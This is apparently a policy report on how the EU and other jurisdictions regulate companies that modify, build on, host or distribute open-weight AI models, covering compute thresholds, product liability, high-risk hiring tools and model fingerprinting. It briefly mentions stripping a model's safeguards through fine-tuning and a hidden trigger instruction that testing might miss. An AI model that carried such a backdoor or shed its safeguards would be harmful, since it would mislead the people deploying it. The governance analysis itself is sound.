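Heavy use of compute can also be harmless. A company could exceed the threshold by training a model on five trillion tokens of Finnish and Estonian text, and only make it better at translation.

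The one-third rule still has practical advantages. A company can work out whether it would be legally responsible before it starts, without a laboratory. Hugging Face hosted more than 900,000 models of all kinds when Williams and colleagues wrote, many of them apparently modified versions of other models. A threshold low enough to include the hospital group would also include a large share of those who modified these models, and the AI Office could not read their paperwork. For models without systemic risk, the duties are mostly documentation, so little is lost by exempting small modifiers.

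The rule works worst for the strongest open models. Someone who removes the safeguards from a systemic-risk model with a day's training and publishes the result changes the risk far more than the Finnish translator does. The European Commission could argue that this is a significant change in systemic risk, since its compute test is only indicative. But its *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they use more than a third of the original compute. A company that relied on this answer would have a strong defence.

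### Three ways to regulate modification

Williams and colleagues work at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute in Oxford, and write mainly about the EU and the UK. Their definition of a modifier is broader than the Commission's because it includes anyone who adds scaffolding to a model. They compare three approaches, which a government can combine.

A government could regulate modifiers directly by requiring them to register, document their changes, test the modified model, restore weakened safeguards and report incidents. The regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without waiting for the original developer to do so. Honest companies would know their legal duties, and even a simple register would show the regulator who is modifying which models.

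The main drawback of making modifiers legally responsible is how many of them there are, from students to multinational companies. Fixed compliance costs would hurt small firms most, and some would ignore the rules because they could not afford to comply or did not expect anyone to check. A modifier may also know too little about the original model to judge the effects of the change.

A government could make original developers limit how others modify their models. A developer might have to test how outsiders could make its model more dangerous, vet customers before letting them fine-tune it, watch what they do, cap the amount of fine-tuning, and cut off those who break the rules. It could also leave a safety margin, so that the model stays acceptably safe after likely changes. This approach puts the duties on a few rich companies, several of which already do some of these things.

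No developer can predict every modification of its model, and a developer that fears being punished for its customers' changes may forbid useful ones or monitor its customers constantly. If the law does not cover those who modify models, the regulator has no direct way to stop them. A developer might also set up a subsidiary to run training that is illegal for the parent company.

**A government could rely on tort law and guidance.** Tort law lets people claim compensation from those who wrongfully harm them. The government could clarify how it applies to those who modify models and publish voluntary advice on good practice. Tort law can deal with dangers that no legislator foresaw, and it penalises only harm that has happened. The government can issue advice quickly, and courts may use it to decide whether a company took reasonable care.

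But a victim may find it very hard to prove that a modifier was careless and that this carelessness caused the injury. Courts also develop the law slowly, and many small modifiers will not follow voluntary advice.

### Choosing which modifiers to cover

A government that regulates modifiers has to decide which ones to cover. Williams and colleagues look for a criterion that tracks risk, is easy to measure, is hard to game and does not cover too many people. They find that none of the main candidates meets all four conditions.

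| Criterion | Advantage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the modifier | Easy to measure | Poor guide to risk |
| Control over the weights | Covers modifiers that are more able to reduce the risk | May penalise open models unfairly |
| Compute or money spent on the change | Easy to measure | Misses cheap removal of safeguards; a modifier can stop just below the limit |
| Dangerous subjects in the fine-tuning data | Targets some of the riskier changes | Hard to separate from ordinary science, such as general biology |
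| Changes to safety features | Fairly good guide to some risks | Does not show how large the change was |
| Improvement in abilities | Good guide to some risks | Requires tests, which can only follow the change |
| Compute used for the original model | Larger models are generally more capable | Does not take account of what the modifier did |

They therefore combine several criteria. They recommend that governments begin with voluntary guidance, such as advising modifiers to choose models whose developers provide documentation and accept incident reports, and not to release a version whose risks they cannot reduce to an acceptable level. Any law for original developers should require them to consider likely modifications when they assess a model's risks. Meanwhile, governments should investigate whether modified models are causing harm and prepare narrow rules in case guidance and duties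 on original developers are not enough.

Under the narrow rules that Williams and colleagues sketch, a modifier would have duties only if the law already covered the original model. The modifier must also have significantly altered the safeguards on purpose or knowingly, or have had another reason to believe that its change could create an unacceptable risk. Such reasons include a warning from the original developer, much better results on tasks from a high-risk field, and heavy use of compute. They suggest that the compute threshold for modifiers might start at 10% of the threshold at which the law covers original developers. With the EU's systemic-risk threshold, this would be 10^24 FLOP, less than half of what the one-third rule allows in the 70-billion-parameter example.

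A modifier covered by these rules would have to register and explain what it had changed and why. It would then have to show that the risk was still acceptable or that it had dealt with it, for instance by running the model only in a restricted environment. The government could exempt modifiers of a model if its developer had shown that the model could not cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards.

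This proposal fits the danger better than the Commission's test. It covers someone who knowingly strips the safeguards from a powerful model, however little compute this takes, and exempts the Finnish translator unless its owners have reason to expect trouble. But it depends on what modifiers know and how honestly they judge their own work. Criminals will not register, so at most the duty to register might give the authorities an easier offence to prove.

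### What remains when the weights are public

Requiring original developers to limit modification mostly fails for an open-weight model from abroad. Williams and colleagues concede that many of the measures would be impractical for open models. Moonshot, for example, has no control over copies of Kimi K3 on private servers. It could check who downloads the official file, but the check would fail once anyone passed on a copy. It could forbid dangerous modifications in its licence, but to enforce that it would have to find the modifier and sue.

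A developer can still test its model before release, leave a safety margin and publish what it finds. These measures are valuable, and the EU has a large enough market to demand them from a foreign developer, but New Zealand or Chile would have much less bargaining power.

The remaining options are direct rules for domestic modifiers, tort law and guidance. Direct rules are in one respect easier to apply to open models than to closed ones, because a company that holds the weights can test its modified version thoroughly, while a customer who fine-tunes a closed model through the developer's service has much less access to the model. The scheme sketched by Williams and colleagues covers only modifications of models that the law already regulates, so a small country would have to adapt it. A country without rules for original developers would first need its own list of models or a compute threshold.

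Williams and colleagues also look at how other industries control modifications. In aviation, anyone who wants to alter a certified aircraft needs a supplemental certificate confirming that the whole aircraft is still safe. Airlines cannot legally fly without the right papers, and inspectors can find their aircraft. But a company that runs a modified model on its own servers needs no permit, and the authorities may never learn that the model exists. Direct rules will therefore work best for modifiers that sell to the public or to regulated businesses. Governments can also make it a crime to create certain modified models, as some do for models that generate child sexual abuse images.

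### When a modifier must pay for harm

EU law will soon remove one of the main weaknesses of tort law, the need to prove that a company was careless. The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) requires a manufacturer to compensate people injured by its defective product, even if the company took all reasonable care. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

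The directive does not apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Posting software in an open repository is not commercial in itself. Charging for it is commercial, and so is supplying it in exchange for personal data, unless the supplier uses the data only to improve the software's security or compatibility with other systems. The directive therefore doesn't cover a student who uploads a fine-tuned model as a hobby. It probably does cover a company that gives away weights to win customers, because it also applies to products that a business supplies free of charge. In *Neue Produkthaftung*, Januschewsky (2026), an Austrian blogger about to release an app, tentatively reaches the same view about free tools on company websites. If a business builds non-commercial free software into its own product, the business, not the original author, is liable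 for defects in that software.

It is less certain that weights alone are software. Under the directive, information, such as e-books or "the mere source code of software", is not a product. The directive does not mention model weights. A court would almost certainly treat a working chatbot as a product, but a developer that had posted only a file of numbers could argue that it had supplied information.

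A company that modifies a product can become its manufacturer by selling it under the company's own name. Most companies that sell fine-tuned models do this, so for them the amount of fine-tuning hardly matters. A company can also become the manufacturer by substantially modifying someone else's product, outside the original manufacturer's control, and then supplying it or putting it to commercial use. This second route matters more for a contractor that alters another company's chatbot and leaves the original name on it.

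Product safety law may define a substantial modification for a particular type of product. If it does not, the directive sets two conditions, and the change must meet both:

- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the existing hazard or increases the risk.

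Neither condition depends on the amount of compute, and the Commission's guidelines expressly do not apply to liability law. Fine-tuning on 100 million tokens could be enough to make the hospital group liable.

The definition is hard to apply to open models. A developer that publishes weights expects people to fine-tune them, so it could have foreseen almost any new use in general terms. Under the directive, a modification is also within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer authorises it, and an open licence authorises everyone to modify the model. Read literally, this could make the original developer liable for strangers' changes, though courts may well reject that reading. According to the directive's preamble, manufacturers do not consent to someone connecting another product to theirs merely by failing to forbid it. But an open licence gives permission, and no court has yet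 applied the new rules to one.

### A claim against a modifier

Suppose a company in Munich fine-tunes a downloaded Chinese model on 100 million tokens and sells the result under its own name as an app that advises patients on doses. The app recommends a dangerous dose and a patient ends up in hospital. The company's fine-tuning is far below the one-third threshold, so the company is not a provider of the model under the AI Act, but it is the manufacturer of the app.

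The patient has to prove that the app was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. Once her claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, she only has to show that the defect, or its link to her injury, is likely, without having to explain how the model works.

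A company that is liable only because it modified someone else's product can avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part its modification did not affect. This defence makes sense for a car with new brakes, but it would be very hard to use for a language model, because fine-tuning can adjust billions of numbers at once and nobody can easily say which of them produced the bad advice. The Munich company can't use the defence anyway, because it sold the app under its own name. It also can't rely on a disclaimer in its terms of use to reject the patient's claim.

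The company could try to recover the money from the Chinese developer, but it would have to show that the developer was also liable and then enforce a judgment. The patient could in principle sue the importer or EU representative of a foreign developer. But if the company downloaded the model directly, there may be no importer, and the AI Act does not require a representative for an exempt open model. The Munich company may be the only party from which she can realistically get compensation, so it has a good reason to choose a well-documented model and test its own version before selling it.

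Under the directive, only individuals can claim, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, or damage to property or data. It excludes property used only for work and any data used for work. Purely financial loss, breaches of privacy and discrimination are not enough by themselves, so a job applicant unfairly rejected by a fine-tuned model has no claim under these rules.

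Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, so a hospital could not use it to recover the cost of a ransomware attack. A patient injured during the attack might be able to sue the maker of the hospital's software if a defect had let the attackers in, because the maker's liability is not reduced by the attackers' part in the harm. Suing the company that fine-tuned the attackers' model would be much harder. The patient would first have to trace the attack to that model, then convince a court that the model was defective because it helped criminals.

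### How far member states have got

Every member state must write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Governments may make their versions stricter or more lenient only where the directive allows it, but Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns that they may still interpret it differently. The old rules continue to apply to products put on the market before that date, although a substantial modification after it can bring an older product under the new rules. A company that substantially modifies a 2025 open model in 2027 could therefore face a claim under the new rules.

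Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in October, as the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) confirms, and Januschewsky reports that the official gazette published it on 27 October. Austria had only a ministry's draft on 4 December, five days before the deadline. Other member states were probably behind too, since Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* describes many as making no progress in the middle of the year. Northern Ireland, though outside the EU, must adopt the rules by the same date, according to CMS's *Transposition Time*.

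A country that is late in writing the directive into national law leaves its residents worse off, because a directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If the Munich company had sold its app in a country that had not yet passed such a law, a patient there might have to rely on the old product liability rules, under which lawyers disputed whether software was a product.

Claims for harms that the directive leaves out depend on other laws, and often on proof of fault. The Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but later withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that build, adapt and use a model. Later in October, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability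 rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the parliament were split over whether to bring such rules back.

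## Duties on companies that build and run services on open models

Few companies that build on an open-weight model come close to the one-third threshold, so the EU AI Act seldom makes them providers of the model. It can still make them providers of an AI system, the finished software that people use, which the Act distinguishes from the model. The Act's rules on sensitive uses such as hiring apply to the system.

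Suppose a software company in Rotterdam with 40 employees downloads one of Alibaba's Qwen models and fine-tunes it on old job applications. It sells the result under its own name as a tool that reads CVs, ranks the applicants and briefly explains each ranking. It also uses the tool to hire its own staff.

### Provider and deployer at once

According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the provider of a system is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name. The Rotterdam company is therefore the provider of its tool. It is also a deployer because it uses the tool in its own recruitment, and every employer that buys the tool is a deployer too.

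A company can also become the provider of a system that someone else built. Under the European Commission's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July 2026, this happens to anyone who puts their own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank, gives the example of a company that licenses a general-purpose chatbot and prompts it to filter CVs. That company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even though it has changed only the chatbot's purpose.

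The Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use, and the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 interpret this broadly. They cover tools that score CVs for "suitability" even if a human recruiter makes the final decision, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). The test is whether the output heavily influences who advances, according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*. The Act's exceptions for minor tasks do not apply to systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by their CVs almost certainly counts as profiling. Releasing the tool under an open-source licence would not exempt it, because the Act's open-source exemption excludes high-risk systems.

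An employer that gives all its staff a general assistant, perhaps an open model on its own server, is harder to classify. HR staff may use it to summarise CVs or compare candidates' skills and degrees. CERRE finds it unclear whether this makes the employer a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many deployers into providers of high-risk systems. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft are among its members that supported the series, and a higher threshold would suit them. But a high threshold would let an employer get much the same result as the Rotterdam tool by pasting CVs into a chat window, without any of the duties.

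### What the two roles require

As a provider, the Rotterdam company must manage the tool's risks, check its data for errors and bias, and write technical documentation. It must build in logging and human oversight, give employers instructions, and make the tool accurate and secure enough for its purpose. It must also have a quality-management system, register the tool in an EU database, and keep monitoring it after the sale.

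Before selling the tool, the company must carry out its own conformity assessment, a formal check that the tool meets the requirements. Among the uses on the Act's list, only biometric systems may need an outside assessor.

The employers' duties are lighter. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
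- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, stop using it if it may present a serious risk, and report serious incidents;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell applicants that it is using the system on them, and inform its workers and their representatives before using such a system at work.

*Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator RTR, says a rejected applicant can also ask the employer for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Applicants can do this only if they believe the decision harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights.

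Fines for breaking these rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. If the Rotterdam company has a turnover of €5 million, it can't be fined more than €150,000, whereas a model developer of the same size could in theory be fined the full €15 million.

### What applies now and what the EU has postponed

The European Union's rules for high-risk AI were due to start in August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

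| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, including inferring emotions at work; a duty to promote AI literacy among staff |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties for chatbots, deepfakes and generated content |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marking for generative systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses, including recruitment |
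| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in products such as medical devices |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk rules for older systems intended for public authorities |

The delay may be permanent for some products. If the Rotterdam company lawfully puts its tool on the market before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the tool without meeting the high-risk requirements, unless the design changes significantly or the tool is intended for public authorities. A single sale before the deadline is enough, because the date of the first unit counts for all later ones.

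This gives the company a reason to launch early and then leave the tool unchanged. An open model makes that easier, because nobody can withdraw the old version or force the company to update it. An applicant in 2029 could be assessed with a 2027 tool whose provider never had to test it for bias under the Act, while the provider of a safer tool launched in 2028 would have to go through the whole procedure.

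The transparency duties that took effect in August 2026 do little to help job applicants. Providers must make sure that people know when they are talking to an AI system, unless it is obvious, but the Commission excludes tools that work only in the background. A CV ranker has no contact with applicants, so the duty does not cover it. If the Rotterdam company added a chatbot to interview applicants, it would have to tell them at the start of the first conversation that they were talking to an AI system.

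The company may also have to mark the explanations its tool writes so that software can recognise them as AI-generated. Scores are exempt because they are short sequences of numbers, as are some outputs used between businesses. The original developer of an open language model can't do this marking reliably. Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*, based on a workshop held with GitHub in 2024, found it infeasible to embed a watermark in such a model's weights. But whoever runs the model can add a mark while it generates text, so the Rotterdam company is better placed than Alibaba to comply.

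Until December 2027, job applicants in the EU must rely mainly on older laws. Data protection law restricts significant decisions that are fully automated, and equality law forbids discrimination however the employer reaches its decision.

### Meeting the duties without the developer's records

The Rotterdam company needs information about Qwen to assess its tool. If Qwen qualifies for the open-release exemption, Alibaba does not have to give companies that build on it the information that the developer of a closed model must provide. Article 25(4) of the Act seems to fill this gap. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies a component to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the provider needs.

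The Omnibus added AI models to this list of components and introduced fines for breaches, after a push from the European Parliament. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that Parliament's negotiators had agreed on such changes in March. The duty does not apply to people who publish components under an open-source licence, but this exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models. The European Commission's *Recital 89* only encourages developers of other open components to adopt documentation practices such as model cards (short descriptions of a model and its limits).

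It is hard to see how such an agreement could work for a downloaded model. The Rotterdam company never spoke to Alibaba. It accepted a standard licence, which typically disclaims all warranties and offers no help. Alibaba has little reason to negotiate with thousands of companies that pay it nothing. Because the Act puts the duty on both parties, a strict regulator could fault the Rotterdam company for not having an agreement. The duty starts with the other high-risk rules in December 2027, so the Commission still has time to say whether published documentation can replace an individual contract.

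The separate duty in Article 25(2) helps even less. It requires the original provider of a system to give a new provider documentation, details of known limitations and access for testing, but Alibaba supplied a model rather than a system. A provider can also avoid this duty by clearly stating that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. CERRE notes that Article 25(4) has no such exception, and finds it unclear how the two provisions fit together.

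In practice, the company has to do much of the work itself. It can do more than one might expect:

| Duty | What the company can do itself | What it would need from Alibaba |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Test the tool on realistic vacancies and applications | Known failures of the base model |
| Data quality | Check and describe its fine-tuning data | Origin and make-up of the original training data |
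| Accuracy and robustness | Compare rankings with those of experienced recruiters | Results of tests too expensive to repeat |
| Logging and human oversight | Build both into the software | Nothing |
| Technical documentation | Describe the tool, the fine-tuning and the base model it used | How Alibaba trained and evaluated the model |

The company can test for bias without access to Qwen's training data. It could take 2,000 CVs and run each twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. Suppose 60 candidates make the shortlist only with the man's name and 20 only with the woman's. If the system favoured neither sex, these 80 should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 tests. The company would then know that it had a problem, but not what caused it.

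Some tests need sensitive data, such as applicants' ethnic origin. The Omnibus lets providers use such data to detect and correct bias, but only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be adequate. They must also restrict access and delete the data afterwards.

Because the company holds the weights, it can keep the exact version it tested and repeat the tests years later if an applicant complains. But testing cannot prove that a model has no rare faults, such as a hidden instruction that takes effect only when a CV contains a certain phrase. It also cannot establish where the original training data came from.

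The EU lets small companies use a simplified form for their technical documentation, which the Commission must draw up, and set up a quality-management system in a simpler way. This saves them writing time but does not give them the missing facts about the base model.

### When an update creates new duties

Once the high-risk rules take effect, a substantial modification to an assessed system requires a new assessment. CERRE describes a retailer that buys a tool for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs, then uses it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and adds a feature that analyses video recordings. These changes are likely to be a substantial modification, and if the retailer made them itself, it becomes the provider.

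Smaller changes are harder to judge. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it each year on new applications, or lower the score a candidate needs to reach the shortlist. Lowering the score leaves the model unchanged but can alter who gets an interview. Much depends on what the provider foresaw in its first assessment, so the Rotterdam company has an incentive to describe its planned changes as broadly as it can.

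Replacing the base model is a bigger change, because a new version may rank candidates quite differently even after the same fine-tuning, and Alibaba releases new versions often. The company would have to show that its original assessment covered the change, which is difficult if it made that assessment before seeing the new model. The Act apparently does not require the company to tell Alibaba that it has modified the model, so Alibaba may not know whom to warn if it discovers a fault.

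### The same company in Korea, Japan and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers businesses that develop and supply AI and those that use someone else's AI to offer a product or service. It also applies to foreign companies whose activities affect the Korean market or Korean users. If the Rotterdam company sold its tool in South Korea, the Act would cover it whichever model it had used.

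The Korean law's category of high-impact AI covers decisions that significantly affect a person's rights, and the law names hiring as an example. A supplier of high-impact AI must manage risks, protect users, arrange human supervision and keep records of what it has done. It must also be able to explain the results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data. This duty to explain applies only as far as is technically feasible, which would help a company that knows little about Qwen's training. A company that is unsure whether its tool is high-impact can ask the science ministry.

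Under the Korean law, an employer that only buys the tool has far fewer duties than it would in the EU. The recipient of an AI product is a "user", and most duties fall on the supplier. Applicants are "affected persons", who should be able to get a meaningful explanation where this is technically and reasonably possible, but the law gives little detail on how they can enforce this against an employer.

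The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000. A company can be fined for failing to tell users in advance that a product relies on high-impact or generative AI, failing to appoint a required domestic representative, or disobeying an order from the ministry. Poor risk management therefore leads to a fine only if the company disobeys a ministry order to correct it. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines, so companies have faced little risk of one in 2026.

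Japan's AI Promotion Act, fully in force since September 2025, imposes no fines. Businesses are expected to cooperate with government policy, and the government may investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and then give the companies involved guidance or advice. Voluntary guidelines for business give separate advice to developers, providers and business users. In Japan, the binding rules for the Rotterdam tool come from other laws, chiefly the personal information law and the Employment Security Act, which restricts what information recruiters may collect about applicants. A large Japanese employer will probably follow official advice to protect its reputation, but a small foreign software supplier with no office in Japan has much less reason to do so.

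China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, whatever the risk to job applicants. They exclude companies that use generative AI without offering it to the public. The Rotterdam company's Chinese subsidiary would not need approval under the Measures if it used the tool only to rank its own applicants, but it probably would if it opened a careers chatbot to the public.

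In China, a service offered to the public that could influence opinion or mobilise people must pass a security assessment and be filed with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China. In practice, a company with its own model files that model, along with test results and information about its training data. A company that directly calls a model somebody else has already filed can use a simpler registration with the regulator's local office. Alibaba's filing could therefore simplify the process for a company that uses Qwen unchanged, but a company that fine-tunes Qwen may well have to file its own version.

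Other countries could copy China's rule that a service must display the name and filing number of the filed model it uses, either prominently or on its product page. The rule lets Chinese users find out which model a service uses, which Cursor's customers in Canada or Australia could not learn from the launch of Composer 2. The Chinese system is otherwise a poor example to follow for protecting job applicants, because its content tests concentrate on the content a service gives the public, including on political subjects.

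China's Personal Information Protection Law gives job applicants more protection. It requires automated decisions to be transparent and fair. People can demand an explanation of an automated decision that significantly affects them, and can refuse a decision made by automated means alone. These rights also apply to internal hiring tools, whatever model the employer uses.

### What the UK and Canada have instead

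Neither the UK nor Canada has a general AI statute. In the UK, the employer's main duties come from data protection and equality law. If software alone makes a significant decision about an applicant, the employer must tell the applicant, let them contest the decision and provide human intervention on request. The Equality Act 2010 prohibits discrimination in recruitment however the employer selects candidates, so an employer can't defend a discriminatory shortlist by saying that Qwen produced it.

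The UK has no general duty on the builder of a hiring tool to test it and record which model it uses before the first sale. An applicant normally has to suspect discrimination before anyone investigates, which is difficult when all they see is a rejection email.

Canada's federal government proposed an Artificial Intelligence and Data Act that would have regulated "high-impact" systems, but the bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. A voluntary federal code for generative AI remains, along with privacy and human rights law. Some provinces regulate particular uses. Since January 2026, Ontario employers with at least 25 employees have had to disclose in public job advertisements any use of AI to screen, assess or select applicants. In Quebec, a business must tell people when it makes a decision about them entirely by automated means. On request, it must also give its reasons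 and let the person put their case to a member of staff.

Ontario's rule requires one sentence in a job advertisement telling applicants that the employer uses software to read applications. It applies whatever software the employer uses, and it took effect almost two years before the EU will require employers to tell applicants the same thing. The rule does not make the software fairer, but applicants who know it was used can at least ask questions about it.

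### How a regulator could find out which model a product runs

If researchers discover that a particular version of Qwen systematically marks down candidates with career breaks, a regulator will want to know which hiring tools contain it. The easiest way to find out is to ask companies which base model they used. A modifier can name the base model on its repository page, and a law can require a seller to name it in the product, as China does. This works well when companies are honest, but Rakuten and Cursor both disclosed the origins of their models more fully only after outsiders had noticed signs of those origins.

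The EU relies more on documentation. The technical file for a high-risk system must describe any pre-trained components from third parties and how the provider used or modified them, so the Rotterdam company will have to name Qwen there. The authorities can demand this file, but applicants and employers have no general right to see it. The public register does not expressly require the name of the base model. Adding it to the form would let a regulator find every registered product built on a faulty model in minutes.

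A regulator that doubts a company's declaration can inspect its system. If the company uses Qwen unchanged, an inspector can compute a hash, a short code derived from every byte of a file, and compare it with the hash of Alibaba's published file. Matching hashes show that the files are the same. The test can't identify a model that has been fine-tuned or compressed, because changing even one byte produces a different hash.

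Inspectors can then compare the models' weights directly. Light fine-tuning changes most weights only slightly, so the weights of a lightly fine-tuned Qwen model will correlate almost perfectly with the original's. Models trained separately from random starting points show almost no such correlation, even if they have the same architecture. A dishonest company can rearrange the weights without changing how the model behaves, but an expert can often detect this. Getting access to the weights is harder, since they may be on a foreign host's server.

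Model fingerprinting can work from outside. An examiner sends the product unusual prompts and compares its answers with those of known models. Suppose Qwen gives a distinctive answer to each of ten prompts, and an unrelated model has a 5% chance of giving the same answer to any one of them. If these chances are independent, the probability that an unrelated model matches at least eight times is:

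45 × 0.05^8 × 0.95^2 + 10 × 0.05^9 × 0.95 + 0.05^10 ≈ 1.6 × 10^-9

This is less than two in a billion. Real evidence is weaker because one coincidence makes others more likely. Developers often train models on similar data or on each other's outputs. Heavy fine-tuning can also erase the distinctive answers, and the Rotterdam tool returns only rankings and short explanations, which give an examiner little evidence.

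An original developer can make its model easier to identify in other companies' products by training a secret response, or fingerprint, into it before release. Partnership on AI lists digital signatures and fingerprints among 15 measures for managing the risks of open models. But a foreign developer has to be willing to add the fingerprint and share it with the regulator. For most countries, fingerprinting is more useful for choosing which products to inspect than for proving a case in court.

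### How information gets lost on the way to the product

The best measurements of this problem concern licences. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced licences from 364,000 datasets and 1.6 million models on Hugging Face to 140,000 projects on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. In 35.5% of the cases in which a model passed into an application, its developers dropped restrictive clauses and released the application under permissive terms.

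Suppose a developer forbids the use of its model in hiring. Someone else builds the model into an open-source toolkit and releases the whole package under a standard permissive licence. The Rotterdam company reads the toolkit's licence, finds no restriction and builds its hiring product. It has unknowingly broken the developer's terms, and a regulator that relied on the toolkit's licence would also miss the restriction.

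The study measured licence terms in public software projects, not test results or safety warnings in commercial products, and companies with lawyers may do better. But a licence is among the easiest documents to pass on, since it is usually a standard text with a name that software can read. If developers lose it in more than a third of cases, they probably lose longer and less standardised documents, such as evaluation reports, at least as often.

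Much of the loss looks preventable. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype that encodes almost 200 licence clauses and can resolve 86.4% of the licence conflicts in applications. A repository or a large buyer could run such a check automatically, though it would not recover a test report that the original developer never published.

### Whether national authorities are ready

National authorities, rather than the AI Office, will normally supervise the Rotterdam company and the employers that use its hiring tool. The AI Office has exclusive responsibility for a system built on a general-purpose model only if the same company or corporate group made both the system and the model, with some exceptions. If Alibaba sold an almost identical tool built on Qwen, the AI Office would generally be in charge.

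Member states had to name these authorities by 2 August 2025. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission about their single point of contact, according to a European Parliament briefing cited by 高 (2026) in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*. Germany also missed the deadline, and its cabinet approved a draft law to set up the system only in February 2026, according to the consultancy Advisori's *KI-MIG decided*. More countries will have reported since March, but an authority also needs staff who can read a technical file and test a model, which is harder to arrange than a contact point.

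The postponement of the high-risk rules gives governments time to hire staff to enforce them, but national authorities have been mainly responsible for enforcing the transparency duties since August. A company that doesn't tell interviewees they are talking to a chatbot may be investigated in one member state but find that another has no authority responsible for enforcement. CERRE warns that national authorities may make inconsistent decisions about a modified system sold in several countries, and wants the AI Office to issue common guidance.

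### Who should be responsible

*Responsibility follows control*, an essay on the blog dri.es by the founder of the open-source website software Drupal, defends the general approach of these laws. Different parties train, distribute and use an open model, so it proposes that each should answer for the choices it controls. The original developer would be responsible for testing and release, the repository for showing where a file came from, the product builder for what the system may do and when a person must approve its actions, and users for deliberate misuse.

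The essay compares this with road safety. Governments set standards for carmakers and license drivers, and many American states let victims sue a bar that served a visibly drunk customer who later caused harm. Each rule applies to someone who could have prevented the accident. For the same reason, the essay supports blocking a model's publication only if release would make catastrophic harm much easier and a ban would reduce the danger.

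The hiring tool strongly supports this argument. The Rotterdam company and its customers, not Alibaba, decided to rank job applicants, chose the old applications used for fine-tuning and set the score needed for an interview. They can change those choices, and they are within reach of a European court.

The usual reply is that small deployers cannot test what they did not build. A restaurant chain that buys the tool has no data scientists, no access to the weights and perhaps 50 applicants a year, which is far too few to reveal a moderate bias. Even a large organisation can struggle. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital that uses four AI systems from different vendors, where each system's output feeds into the next. The first vendor updates its risk scores to make them more accurate for elderly patients. A later system that uses those scores to set its alarms may then perform worse, even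 though nobody has changed it. The update alone would probably not count as a substantial modification.

A company can also control a product without knowing its flaws. Partnership on AI points to research suggesting that when many parties are involved, some responsibilities can go unmet, and adds that poor documentation can make this worse. *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, an academic article on dividing duties among developers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, bases those duties on foreseeability, benefit and capability as well as control. By those standards, Alibaba should still answer for flaws that only it could reasonably have found, even though it has no control over the finished product.

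The reply is persuasive for deployers but much less so for the companies that build the tools. The EU requires the restaurant chain to follow instructions, put a competent person in charge, keep logs and tell applicants about the tool. The chain can do all of this, and it does not have to evaluate a language model. The Rotterdam company should not be selling its tool to employers if it can't afford to find out whether the tool discriminates. It chose the model, profits from the tool and can run the test with changed names in an afternoon.

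The builder's main problem is a lack of information about the base model, and imposing duties on the builder doesn't supply it. In CERRE's paper, Schnurr argues that responsibility should fall on the actors best placed to manage risk. For some faults in an open model, that actor is a foreign developer who has no contract with the builder and may not respond to its questions. A government could partly fill this gap by testing the most popular base models and publishing the results, along with standard sets of CVs for testing hiring tools. Otherwise, hundreds of small companies would have to repeat the same tests, and most would do them less well.

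## Rules for platforms that distribute weights and companies that run them

Most companies that use an open-weight model either download it from a repository or pay an inference host to run it for them. A government can give orders to both repositories and hosts, but an order to a host achieves much more. The host handles every request its customers make, while a repository has no further contact with a file once someone has downloaded it.

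Some companies both distribute weights and run models. Hugging Face stores weights, but it also has a feature called "Spaces" that lets people use models in a web browser, according to a letter to the company published by the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026). The company can monitor or shut down a Space running on its own servers.

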